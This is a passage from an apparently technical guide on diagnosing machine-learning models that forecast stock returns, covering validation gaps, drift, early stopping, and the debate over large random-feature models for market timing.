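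The spread of the forecasts reveals a collapse, but a working model's forecasts also have a small spread. With a true R² of 0.4%, even the best forecasts have a standard deviation only 6% as large as that of returns, and the ridge regression's forecasts have one about 3% as large. *Validation loss not changing with time series data*, a post on the forum of the PyTorch software library, describes a network whose loss barely fell and whose forecasts looked flat beside the actual daily returns. A working model could produce the same results, but the posted code did contain a fault. It applied dropout to the final output, which randomly replaces some forecasts with zero during training. This hardly affects the loss when zero is almost the best forecast.

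Gains in some months can also cancel losses in others. Suppose a relation with an R² of 0.4% holds in half of the validation months and is absent in the rest. A model that has learned it fully scores 0.4% in the months when it holds and −0.4% in the others, which averages to zero. Earlier in training, when its forecasts were half as large, the model would have scored 0.3% and −0.1%, an average of 0.1%. The average validation R² therefore rises and then falls during training, as it does under overfitting. Plotting validation results by month can distinguish the two cases if there are enough months to average out the noise.

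Training can also fail. Li, Schulwolf and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Transformer Based Time-Series Forecasting for Stock*, predicted the hourly returns of an oil company from the prices of several others. When they set the learning rate too high, the loss stopped changing. They found the cause by plotting the size of the gradient, which had fallen to zero. One of their loss functions applies tanh to the model's output, and the slope of tanh is only 0.0002 at an output of 5. Overly large outputs may therefore have stopped the learning.

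Planting a signal is a more general test for faults. The researcher adds a known function of the features to the returns, large enough to explain 10% of their variance, and trains again. In the running example, least squares should then reach an out-of-sample R² of about 9%. If the R² stays near zero, the code, the penalty or the learning rate is wrong. Repeating the test with a planted R² of 0.4% shows whether the method could detect a realistic signal. Least squares would usually fail this test even if the code were correct, with an average out-of-sample R² of −0.6%.

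Shuffling the training returns removes any real relation between the features and the returns. It is best to shuffle whole dates, so that stocks that fell on the same day still fall together. In the running example, the in-sample R² is 1.4% with real returns and 1.0% with shuffled ones, so most of the improvement on the training data is fitted noise. If models trained on shuffled returns repeatedly beat the baseline on a holdout, the likely cause is leakage or a fault in the scoring code.

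A researcher can also shuffle a model's forecasts without changing the model. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) shuffled a trained model's forecasts for the same horizon, which removed much of the model's advantage. Multiplying forecasts by a constant did not reproduce the trained model's score. Both results suggest that training did more than correct the overall size of the forecasts.

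### Adding a third curve

The main diagnostic compares the training data with two holdouts:

1. Choose a training period, such as 2010–2019, and withhold whole weeks scattered through it as the same-period holdout. Use the following years, such as 2020–2022, as the later-period holdout.
2. After each epoch, calculate the squared error on all three sets with dropout switched off and without the L2 penalty. The training loss that software prints often includes both, and it averages over an epoch in which the weights were still changing.
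3. Convert each loss to an R² by comparing it with the baseline's loss on the same set.
4. Subtract the same-period R² from the training R². This first gap measures overfitting.
5. Subtract the later-period R² from the same-period R². This second gap suggests a change in the market.
6. Repeat the run with a stronger L2 penalty and see which gap closes.

Comparing each loss with a baseline on the same set matters because the sets can differ greatly in volatility. The XGBoost model of Coolsaet and colleagues had a squared error of 54 in training and 10 in the test (in billionths, on rescaled returns), which would suggest that it predicted new data better than old. Their transformer, whose forecasts tended to be closer to zero, had errors of 448 and 6. XGBoost's error was therefore 88% lower than the transformer's in training but 75% higher in the test, which looks like severe overfitting.

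For ridge regression in a stable market, the expected first gap is about $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}(\lambda)/n$, where $\mathrm{df}(\lambda)$ is the effective degrees of freedom. With 50 features, 5,000 observations and no penalty, the gap is 2 percentage points.

The following table is an illustration calculated from the ridge formulas, not from real data. It assumes 5,000 observations of 50 features, which could be 50 versions of one momentum signal. Each feature has a variance of one, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The direction in which all the features move together therefore has a variance of 25.5, and each of the other 49 directions has a variance of 0.5. The shared direction predicts returns with a true R² of 0.4% in the training period and has no predictive power afterwards.

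| Penalty λ | Training R² | Same-period R² | Later-period R² | First gap (points) | Second gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40% | −0.60% | −1.40% | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.96% | 0.27% | −0.50% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.58% | 0.37% | −0.30% | 0.21 | 0.67 |

The heaviest penalty removes about nine tenths of the first gap but only a sixth of the second. It keeps 84% of the coefficient along the shared direction, where the outdated relation lies, and 9% along the other directions, which contain only noise. Without the third curve, a researcher would think the problem was solved, because the same-period R² is close to the highest possible value.

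The two gaps are not always so easy to tell apart. If the features were uncorrelated, a penalty would shrink both gaps by the same proportion. In the running example, the best penalty for the old market would cut the first gap from 2.0 to 0.6 points and, if the relation vanished, the second from 0.8 to 0.2. So if the second gap narrows under a penalty, that does not prove that overfitting caused it. A same-period R² above zero with a later-period R² below zero at every penalty is better evidence that the relation changed.

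### What the holdouts can hide

*Drift Happens* (2026) also uses a same-period reference, withholding 30% of the examples in each time slice. With stock returns, withholding single examples at random can make overfitting look like a change in the market. Suppose 3,000 stocks fall together on one day in March 2020, and the features include that day's interest rate and market volatility. A flexible network can use those values to identify the day and learn that stocks fell on it. If the same-period holdout contains other stocks from that day, the network will predict their falls too. The gap between training loss and same-period loss will then look small, and the overfitting will appear only in the gap between same-period loss and loss on later data.

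Withholding whole weeks prevents most of this, provided the researcher also removes training examples whose return periods overlap the holdout.

Short holdouts make both gaps unreliable. At the heaviest penalty in the illustration, the second gap has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points if each holdout contains 10,000 independent returns. With 1,000 returns, it is 0.5 points, so a true gap of 0.67 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Because stocks move together, it is safer to estimate the standard error from the variation between weeks or months than from the number of rows.

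### Loss by date

The average loss over the later period does not show when the model got worse. To find out, the researcher can freeze the model and plot its loss by calendar month, again relative to the baseline. The example below uses years instead of months to keep it short.

| Year | Daily volatility | Zero forecast's loss | Model's loss | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.4% |
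| Second | 2% | 4.000 | 3.984 | 0.4% |
| Third | 1% | 1.000 | 1.004 | −0.4% |

The model stopped working in the third year. Its loss was higher in the second year only because volatility doubled, so someone looking only at the raw loss could wrongly conclude that the model failed in the second year and recovered in the third.

Monthly scores are very noisy. For a single index and a true R² of 0.4%, the R² for a month of 21 trading days has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. A running total of the differences from the baseline is easier to read, because its slope changes when the model's skill does.

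Differences between months can also be much larger than differences between training runs. In *Towards Financial World Modeling*, Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network with ten random starting points in each of ten months and tested its forecasts of 15-minute US stock returns. The month accounted for 97.2% of the variation in scores. It accounted for 98.9% for forecasts of changes in volatility and 99.9% for forecasts of changes in the gap between buying and selling prices. Testing in more months is therefore far more useful than repeating the training. When calculating standard errors, Merchant and colleagues subtract each month's score for an untrained network, which removes much of the variation between months.

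A sudden break in the plot may come from an error in the code. A user on Numerai's forum, in the post *Something strange with my validation results*, saw a model's correlation with returns change sharply partway through the validation data. The user wondered whether the features or the market had changed, then found errors in the code. After the user fixed them and retrained the model, its performance was much steadier over time.

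### Loss by model age

If a model predicts later data poorly because the relation it learned is outdated, its relative loss should tend to rise with the time since training. This is hard to see with a single frozen model, because its age and the calendar date advance together. Repeated retraining gives models of different ages to compare on the same date. The retraining dates should fall at different times of year. A model retrained every New Year is always one month old at the end of January, so any seasonal pattern would look like an effect of age.

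Accuracy does not always decline steadily as test data gets further in time from the training data. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of changes in data over time, includes a task of classifying portraits from American school yearbooks. Models were more accurate on some photographs from 1991–1996 than on some from 1981–1986, although the training data was closer in time to the earlier ones. *Wild-Time* cites the large drop in scores between test data from the training period and later data as evidence that the data had changed.

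*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) objects that later data may be harder to predict. It divides the old model's accuracy in each later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. If both models do about equally badly, the ratio stays close to one, and the old model's age is not the main problem. For return forecasts, a difference in R² works better than a ratio, because the newer model's R² may be close to zero or negative.

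Merchant and colleagues compared older networks with otherwise identical ones trained closer to the test date. The older networks' return forecasts held up fairly well, but their forecasts of volatility and trading costs deteriorated more. The study used 15-minute returns, so the result may not apply to monthly forecasts.

### Refitting on newer data

A researcher can test for a market change directly by training a second model on more recent data and scoring both models on the same later dates. The second model should have the same features, settings and number of training observations, so that only the age of the data differs.

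In the illustration with 50 correlated features, the old model with the heaviest penalty scores −0.30% after the relation disappears. A model refit on 5,000 newer observations would score about −0.02%. The refit model does better because it hasn't learned the outdated relation, but there is still nothing to predict. If a refit model beats the old one, the old relation has probably weakened or changed. If it also beats the baseline, there is something to predict in the new market.

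A difference in loss between periods is evidence of change only if it is larger than chance would produce. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) compares a model fitted to recent data with one fitted to older data, and treats the older data as harmful only if the model fitted to it does worse by more than statistical noise can explain. When returns are barely predictable, this test can easily miss a real change.

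*When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) tests a network that predicts stock returns by matching price charts with similar earlier ones. A version frozen before 2001 had a Sharpe ratio of 8.49 up to the end of 2009, 7.91 for 2010–2017 and 4.41 for 2018–2025. A version trained on 1993–2007 reached 6.79 over 2010–2025, compared with 5.51 for the frozen one. This suggests that the frozen version's age explains part of the decline, but the newer version also had a longer training history, so sample size may explain some of its advantage.

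*QuantBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for investment models, compares retraining every 3, 6 or 12 months with never retraining, on US stocks from 2021 to 2023. Retraining every three months worked best and never retraining worked worst. However, three years is a short test, and retraining can help by adding data even when the market has not changed.

### Early stopping

Early stopping uses the validation curve to decide when to end training. *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* (2026) trains its network for at most 50 epochs, stops once validation accuracy has not improved for five epochs in a row, and then restores the weights from the best epoch. The number of epochs to wait for an improvement is called the patience.

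In linear regression, stopping early has almost the same effect as an L2 penalty. Gradient descent that starts from zero with learning rate $\eta$ has, after $k$ steps, learned the fraction

$$1-(1-2\eta d_j^2)^k$$

of the least-squares coefficient along a direction with variance $d_j^2$. This is roughly comparable to a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 1/(2\eta k)$. In the illustration, stopping when $2\eta k = 0.2$ would keep 99% of the coefficient along the shared direction and about 10% along the others. Early stopping therefore removes noise much as ridge does, and it also keeps an outdated relation along the shared direction.

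Noise in the validation loss can stop training at the wrong time. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) warns that this is a particular risk with a small validation set. *DeePM* (2026), which trains networks to manage investment portfolios, finds that validation scores can fluctuate between epochs. It uses a moving average of the validation Sharpe ratio and doesn't allow training to stop in the first 20 iterations.

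The tolerance, which is the smallest drop in validation loss that counts as an improvement, can also be set too high. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 16%, their variance in decimals is about 0.026, and the squared-error loss is about the same. A tolerance of 0.001 then means the loss must fall by about 4%, which is ten times the largest reduction possible when the true R² is 0.4%. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) sets the tolerance as a fraction of the validation loss early in training. The tolerance then doesn't depend on the units, but for returns the fraction would still have to be far below 0.4%.

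Li and colleagues found that, at a moderate learning rate, validation loss tended to be lowest after the first epoch, then rose, levelled off and slowly fell again. Early stopping with a patience of five epochs could have ended the run before the later decline began. They reduced the plateau by lowering the learning rate whenever validation loss stopped improving, and by changing the size of the network.

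A precise validation curve can still give the wrong stopping point if the next period differs from the validation period. When all coefficients halve after validation, the best forecasts are half as large, so training should have stopped sooner. *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping* (2022) found a similar mismatch outside finance. When the test data differed from the validation data, the best stopping time varied widely and was never later than the one chosen in validation.

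The choice of validation dates can therefore affect test results. *QuantBench* tuned a model's settings on three kinds of validation data and measured the correlation between its forecasts and returns on separate test data. The correlation was 3.9% with randomly chosen validation data, 3.3% with the last part of the history and 1.7% with scattered fragments. The first two results are too close to rank, since the second varied by about 0.8 points between runs. *QuantBench* suggests that random selection did well because it covered more varied conditions.

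### Online early stopping

Wong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Time-varying neural network for stock return prediction*, adapted early stopping to a market that keeps changing. Their algorithm moves forward one month at a time. To forecast returns in June, it does the following:

1. It takes the network's weights from the previous round, trains them on April's returns and checks the loss on May's after each step. It keeps the weights with the lowest loss and records how many steps they took.
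2. It averages this number of steps over all past months.
3. Starting from the weights it kept, it trains on May's returns for the average number of steps.
4. It uses the resulting network to forecast June.

If the relation changes slowly, training on April's data also improves the forecast for May, so the best number of training steps is high. If a coefficient alternated between 1 and −1 every month, the best number would be zero, because each update would make the next forecast worse.

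Wong and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated data with 200 stocks, 100 features and 180 months. It reached an out-of-sample R² of 50%, while a network trained on an expanding window scored −7%. But the simulation strongly favours an adaptive method, because the true R² in the test months was about 70% and each feature's effect changed so quickly that its correlation with its value five years earlier was only 0.05.

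They then used US stock returns from 1957 to 2016, testing on the last 30 years. Their baseline was a network retrained every year on an expanding window, following the design of Gu and colleagues.

| Result, 1987–2016 | Online early stopping | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly correlation between forecasts and returns | 4.53% | 3.82% |
| Out-of-sample R² against the zero forecast | −2.48% | 0.22% |
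| Forecast monthly return, top tenth of stocks minus bottom tenth | 7.78% | 2.92% |
| Actual monthly return, top tenth minus bottom tenth | 2.41% | 2.39% |
| Sharpe ratio of that portfolio | 0.83 | 1.63 |

Online early stopping ranked stocks better but had a much larger squared error. It forecast a difference between the best and worst stocks about three times as large as the actual one. Training on one month at a time may also have led the network to carry that month's market-wide rise or fall into the next forecast.

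Part of the expanding-window network's high Sharpe ratio came from very small companies, whose shares are hard to trade. When Wong and colleagues excluded these companies and predicted each stock's return relative to the others in the same month, online early stopping had the higher Sharpe ratio, at 0.82 compared with 0.69. Its R² was still negative, at −1.37%. The two networks' forecasts had a correlation of only 36%, and averaging them raised the Sharpe ratio to 0.96.

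## Tests on decades of stock returns: do larger models predict better?

In tests on past data, large models have predicted the returns of individual US stocks better than small linear regressions, provided something limits how much noise the large models fit. The evidence that very large models can predict the stock market as a whole is much weaker, and economists disagree about what it means.

### The 2020 benchmark

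Later studies often compare their results with those of Gu and colleagues (2020), who tested a range of models on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. They described each stock by 94 characteristics, such as its size and past returns. To these they added the product of each characteristic and each of eight economy-wide variables, plus 74 industry indicators, for a total of 920 features.

With the time-ordered splits described earlier and test years from 1987 to 2016, the monthly out-of-sample R² against the zero forecast was:

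| Model | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, 3 features | 0.16% |
| Linear regression, all features | far below zero |
| Elastic net, all features | 0.11% |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% |
| Partial least squares | 0.27% |
| Trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% |

The three features in the first row are company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and momentum, which is a stock's return over roughly the past year. The elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties. Principal components regression and partial least squares replace the features with a few combinations of them.

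Adding hundreds of features to an ordinary regression ruined its forecasts, as expected from the formula for estimation error. Methods that limited the noise made the extra features usable, and flexible models then improved the forecasts a little more. That improvement came mainly from interactions between features, such as momentum predicting returns differently for small companies than for large ones. A model that allowed each feature a curved effect but no interactions did not reliably beat the linear models.

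Larger models predicted better only up to a fairly small size. Networks did best with three hidden layers and got worse with four or five, and the trees selected for the tree methods had fewer than six leaves on average. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data and the weak signal.

When the stock forecasts were added up to predict the S&P 500, trees and networks reached an R² of 1.08–1.80%, because much of the noise in individual stocks cancels out in an index. The three-feature regression had an R² of −0.22%. An investor who used the network forecasts to decide how much of the index to hold would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for holding it throughout. Over thirty years, each of these ratios has a standard error of about 0.2.

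The most striking results came from a portfolio that buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bets against the tenth with the lowest. With network forecasts, its Sharpe ratio was 1.35 when larger companies received more money and 2.45 when every stock received the same amount. With forecasts from the three-feature regression, the ratios were 0.61 and 0.83. The 2.45 would be especially hard to achieve with real money because it depends on putting as much into tiny companies as into giants.

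### Signals that investors could have known

Many of the 94 characteristics are in the dataset because researchers had already found that they predicted returns. Momentum became well known through a 1993 study of returns from 1965 to 1989, yet the backtest uses it from 1987. So although the coefficients are estimated only from earlier data, the features were chosen partly using later returns.

Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, measured how much this matters. They generated more than 18,000 signals by systematically combining items from company accounts, without checking which combinations earlier research had found useful. They trained boosted trees and neural networks on these signals and formed the same kind of portfolio. The table compares their results for 1987–2019 with those of Gu and colleagues for 1987–2016.

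| Features and method | Monthly return, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Monthly return, weighted by company size | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 features, boosted trees | 2.14% | 1.73 | 0.99% | 0.81 |
| 920 features, neural network | 3.33% | 2.45 | 2.26% | 1.35 |
| 18,000 signals, boosted trees | 0.95% | 1.02 | 0.40% | 0.30 |
| 18,000 signals, neural networks | 0.80–1.17% | 0.74–1.16 | 0.21–0.74% | 0.16–0.70 |

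The boosted trees' returns are less than half as large with the 18,000 signals as with the 920 features, but they are still statistically significant, with t-statistics of 6.63 for equal weights and 2.34 for size weights. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance in a single test.

Poor programming does not explain the gap, because the same code produced higher equal-weighted Sharpe ratios with other predictors. Li and colleagues got ratios between 2.21 and 2.81 when they ran it on a collection of published predictors, and boosted trees reached 3.64 on another collection.

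Besides hindsight, the tests differ in their inputs. The 18,000 signals come from company accounts, while price trends were the most informative features in the 2020 benchmark. Li and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 120 past monthly returns for each stock. In that test, boosted trees had Sharpe ratios of 1.77 with equal weights and 0.66 with size weights, much closer to the benchmark's 1.73 and 0.81. Some of the gap in the table may come from the missing price data.

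A much simpler method did better on the same 18,000 signals. Each year it ranked the signals by how reliably each had made money so far, bought the portfolios based on the best tenth and bet against those based on the worst tenth. Its Sharpe ratios were 1.60 with equal weights and 1.17 with size weights. The ranking uses only past data, but Li and colleagues took the idea from a 2017 study that had already reported large gains from such signals, so they had reason to expect the method to do well.

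### Turning 15 predictors into 12,000 features

Forecasting the whole market is harder because there is only one return per month. Researchers usually respond by using a small model, but *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) argues for a large one.

Nobody knows the true relation between predictors and returns, so any small model probably has the wrong form. A larger model can approximate more relations, but it also has more coefficients to estimate. They prove that with the best ridge penalty, the better approximation outweighs the added estimation error, so the expected R² and the expected Sharpe ratio both rise as the model includes more of the relevant features. The proof assumes that the market is stable and that features added later are roughly as useful as those added earlier. If a small model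 already has the right form, a larger one predicts worse.

To test this, they needed a way to make a model larger without giving it new information. They used random Fourier features, a method from machine learning that works as follows:

1. Collect 15 predictors each month. Fourteen are standard ones, such as the dividend yield, inflation and the Treasury bill rate, and the last is the previous month's market return. Divide each predictor by its past standard deviation, and divide market returns by their volatility over the previous 12 months.
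2. Draw 15 random numbers from a normal distribution and use them as weights to add the predictors together. Suppose the sum for this month is 0.5.
3. Multiply the sum by a constant $\gamma$, called the bandwidth, and take the sine and cosine. With $\gamma = 2$, the two new features are sin(1) = 0.84 and cos(1) = 0.54, apart from a scaling factor.
4. Repeat with new random weights. After 6,000 draws there are 12,000 features, all calculated from the same 15 predictors.
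5. Fit a ridge regression to the last 12 months and forecast the next month's return.
6. Use the forecast as the size of the investment. A forecast twice as high means holding twice as much of the market, and a negative one means betting against it.
7. Move forward a month and repeat.

The random weights stay fixed, so the algorithm estimates only the coefficients on the features. The model is equivalent to a neural network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Kelly and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the performance figures.

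They also tried windows of 60 and 120 months. The table compares the largest model with linear regressions on the original 15 predictors. The information ratio is the strategy's average return beyond what its exposure to the market explains, divided by the volatility of that extra return.

| Training window | Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 predictors, almost no penalty | below −100% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
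| 12 months | 15 predictors, heavy penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | 15 predictors, heavy penalty | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months | 15 predictors, heavy penalty | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

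With the 12-month window, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio. The 15-predictor model does about as well as the one with 12,000 features when both are heavily penalised. The large model has a clearer advantage in the longer windows, where its information ratio is about twice as high. It also earned returns that the penalised linear strategy does not explain, with t-statistics between 2.2 and 2.5.

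Kelly and colleagues varied the number of features and found that the timing strategy's average return rose with model size up to about one feature per observation. Beyond that point, it levelled off if the penalty was very light and kept rising slowly if it was heavier. The Sharpe ratio also generally rose, except for a dip where the number of features equals the number of observations, which corresponds to the peak in error seen in double descent. Kelly and colleagues consider R² a poor guide to a forecast's value to investors. Making every forecast ten times too large would greatly lower the R² but leave the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

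The strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample, which the researchers interpret as learned behavior. Its average returns and information ratio were about half as large in 1975–2020 as in 1930–1974.

### Does the model learn or follow recent returns?

The dividend yield hardly changes over a year, so twelve months of data gives the model very little from which to learn how the yield predicts returns. Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the model doesn't learn this at all.

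When a ridgeless regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = w_1 r_t + w_2 r_{t-1} + \dots + w_{12}\, r_{t-11}.$$

The weights depend on how similar the predictors were in each past month to what they are now. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between months with predictors $x$ and $x'$ is approximately

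$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\|x-x'\|^2\right).$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.82, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.14. The regression then adjusts for how similar the past months are to each other.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so their current values are usually closer to last month's than to last year's. The latest returns therefore get the largest weights, and the strategy buys after the market has risen. When the predictors fluctuate more, the distances between months grow and all the weights shrink, so the strategy holds less. It therefore follows momentum but scales down in volatile times, whether or not momentum has been profitable. Nagel attributes the reduced holdings before recessions to the same effect, because the predictors tend to become more volatile then.

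A rule with no fitted coefficients can imitate this. It averages the past 12 monthly returns with weights that decline steadily from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, then divides by the recent variance of the predictors. Nagel compared it with the 12,000-feature model on the actual data and on two altered versions:

| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features | Information ratio, simple rule |
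|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered so that they tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Predictors altered to remove most of their information | 0.228 | 0.388 |

On the actual data, controlling for the simple rule removes about two thirds of the large model's extra return, and the remainder has a t-statistic of only 0.9. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

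For the second row, Nagel added random shocks to the returns that partly reversed over the next two months. A model that had learned about momentum from the data should have stopped following it, but this one lost money. The loss is not quite statistically significant. The shocks are also about twice as volatile as the market, which would make 12 months of data even less informative for any method. This could explain why the model failed to profit from the reversals, but not why it bet in the wrong direction.

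The third row uses artificial predictors. Nagel randomly flipped the signs of each predictor's monthly surprises but kept how slowly it moves and how volatile it is. This removes most of the information about future returns, yet performance hardly changed. The preserved volatility could still carry some information.

The theory of Kelly and colleagues also suggests that 12 months is too short. Their main example has a true R² of about 17% and a model with ten features per observation. According to Nagel, the expected Sharpe ratio in that example is only about 0.05, or 0.17 a year if each period is a month. The signal in the actual market is weaker, and the largest model has 1,000 features per observation.

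Nagel finds the same momentum pattern in the market-timing results for 60- and 120-month windows, but is more positive about large models trained on decades of data from many stocks. In a separate study of individual stocks, random Fourier features gave higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12. A model that had learned something should improve with more data, as this one did, but the market-timing strategy did best with the shortest window.

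### Adding an intercept

The original regression has no intercept, the constant that allows a model to forecast the average return when the features say nothing. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* adds one and subtracts each feature's average. The forecast becomes

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \bar r + (s_t - \bar s)^\top\hat\beta,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average return in the training window, $s_t$ contains the features and $\bar s$ their averages. A very heavy penalty shrinks $\hat\beta$ to almost nothing and leaves $\bar r$. If the features truly have no predictive power, this is the best forecast, since the optimal ridge penalty is then infinite.

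The table shows Sharpe ratios for strategies with a 12-month window.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Investing in proportion to the 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, almost no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen by validation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

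The large model does about as well as the 12-month average in both halves of the sample. With the heavy penalty, the two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.97. Since 1975 both have done much worse than holding the market. Investing in proportion to the recent average is a momentum strategy, so this result fits well with Nagel's explanation.

A regression without an intercept can partly replace it with the features, because many of the cosines and sines barely change over a short window and so act almost as constants. Subtracting the features' averages prevents this, and the Sharpe ratio over 1931–2020 falls from 0.46 to 0.12 when the intercept is still left out. Putting the intercept back raises it to 0.45.

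A randomisation test supports the same conclusion. It replaces the features in each training window with those from another randomly chosen period but leaves the returns in place. Across 100 repetitions, the Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43, the same as with the correct features.

As further evidence that the features are useless, the study reports that validation chose the heaviest available penalty in 48% of months. This is less convincing because each choice depends on a single month's return. Returns vary far more than forecasts, so one return will usually lie well above or below the forecasts from every penalty. The penalty with the closest forecast is then often either the lightest or the heaviest, and chance alone could select the heaviest nearly half the time.

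### Kelly and Malamud's defence

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply to several of these criticisms. They argue that the objections have little bearing on the original study's theory or findings, and they present further evidence for large models.

They argue that leaving out the intercept matters little because the average monthly return is only 0.7%. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting* responds that the regressions use returns divided by their volatility, which makes the average 16% of a standard deviation, and that is far from negligible.

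They also object to Nagel's simple rule as a benchmark. Nobody had proposed it before the large model existed, and Nagel designed it to resemble that model's forecasts, which is easier than finding the strategy in advance. This objection is fair against the claim that investors could have used the simple rule all along, but it doesn't show that the large model learned from its training data. The plain 12-month average is harder to dismiss because it is a long-established benchmark.

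Kelly and Malamud also tested the strategy on artificial predictors that move as slowly as the real ones but have constant volatility, and it stopped working. This suggests that slow-moving predictors alone do not explain its performance. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the reason for the strategy to hold less in turbulent times. Both experiments are consistent with the predictors' volatility being useful. Nagel and Kelly and Malamud still disagree about whether the regression learned to use volatility from past returns or would have used it regardless. Nagel's test with reversing returns supports the second explanation.

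Other critics found that performance no longer rises with model size if the researcher averages the forecasts from many sets of random features before scoring them. Kelly and Malamud answer that the average of many small models is itself a large model. Averaging 1,000 regressions with two random features each produces a forecast that uses 2,000 features, so the number of features in each regression is a poor measure of the final forecast's complexity.

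They also stress that small samples limit how much a model can learn, which is the argument behind the lower bound on the true R² described earlier. Chen and colleagues estimated that bound with up to 20,000 random features. These limits could explain why a large model performs poorly, but not why it performs no better than a 12-month average.

The evidence against the original strategy is also inconclusive. In the version without an intercept, the strategy's return beyond what the market and the 12-month average explain has a t-statistic of about 1.8 over 1931–2020, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The average may therefore not explain all of the strategy's return.

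### What happens to a large model when coefficients change

These arguments mostly take the relation between features and returns as fixed. The formula from Coqueret and Laguerre for the cost of outdated coefficients also covers features that affect returns but are missing from the data. Let $\beta$ be the coefficients of the observed features and $\theta$ those of the missing ones. All features are uncorrelated with a variance of one, and $c = p/n$ is the number of observed features per observation. For ridgeless regression with $c > 1$, the loss above the noise floor approaches

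$$\frac{\sigma^2+\|\theta_{\text{train}}\|^2}{c-1} + \frac{\|\beta_{\text{train}}-\beta_{\text{later}}\|^2}{c} + \left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)\|\beta_{\text{later}}\|^2 + \|\theta_{\text{later}}\|^2.$$

The first term is the error from fitting noise, which now includes the effects of missing features. The two middle terms are the errors described earlier, from learning part of the old relation and missing part of the new one. The last term is what the missing features would have predicted in the period after training.

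Subtracting the zero forecast's loss, $\|\beta_{\text{later}}\|^2+\|\theta_{\text{later}}\|^2$, leaves

$$\frac{\sigma^2+\|\theta_{\text{train}}\|^2}{c-1} + \frac{\|\beta_{\text{train}}\|^2 - 2\,\beta_{\text{train}}^\top\beta_{\text{later}}}{c}.$$

If every coefficient halves, the second fraction is zero and the model predicts worse than the zero forecast, however large the model is. Both fractions shrink as $c$ grows, so drift adds little to the squared error of a very large model, whose forecasts are close to zero.

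Drift can still reduce the profits of a timing strategy. Coqueret and Laguerre show that any change in the coefficients lowers the expected return if the new coefficients are no larger overall than the old ones. In their calculations, drift lowers the Sharpe ratio most when the signal is weak. Even their weakest case has a true R² of about 17%, far above what most researchers expect for monthly returns.

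### Fifteen-year periods

Coqueret and Laguerre tested how stable the strategy has been over time by repeating the market-timing experiment with 600 random features and a 12-month window. They averaged the results over 500 sets of random weights and split 1930–2019 into six 15-year periods, a plausible horizon for an investor.

With a light penalty and the original bandwidth of 2, the strategy's average monthly return was 7.24% in 2005–2019 but 0.52% in 1975–1989. At higher bandwidths, even similar months count as different, so the positions and returns shrink towards zero. Returns varied more between periods at lower bandwidths.

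An investor in 1974 might have chosen a bandwidth of 1, because it had earned about 5% a month over the previous 15 years. It earned less than 1% a month over the next 15. The table compares choosing the bandwidth that did best in the previous period with choosing the best one in hindsight. The first period has no earlier period to choose from, so its previous-best column shows the average over all bandwidths.

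| Period | 15 predictors, heavy penalty | 600 features, previous best bandwidth | 600 features, best bandwidth in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1944 | 5.00% | 5.08% | 25.16% |
| 1945–1959 | 15.28% | 23.45% | 28.90% |
| 1960–1974 | 2.92% | −6.78% | 6.73% |
| 1975–1989 | −0.35% | 0.84% | 0.84% |
| 1990–2004 | 7.86% | 4.37% | 4.98% |
| 2005–2019 | 10.38% | 12.11% | 12.11% |
| All periods | 6.40% | 6.51% | 13.12% |

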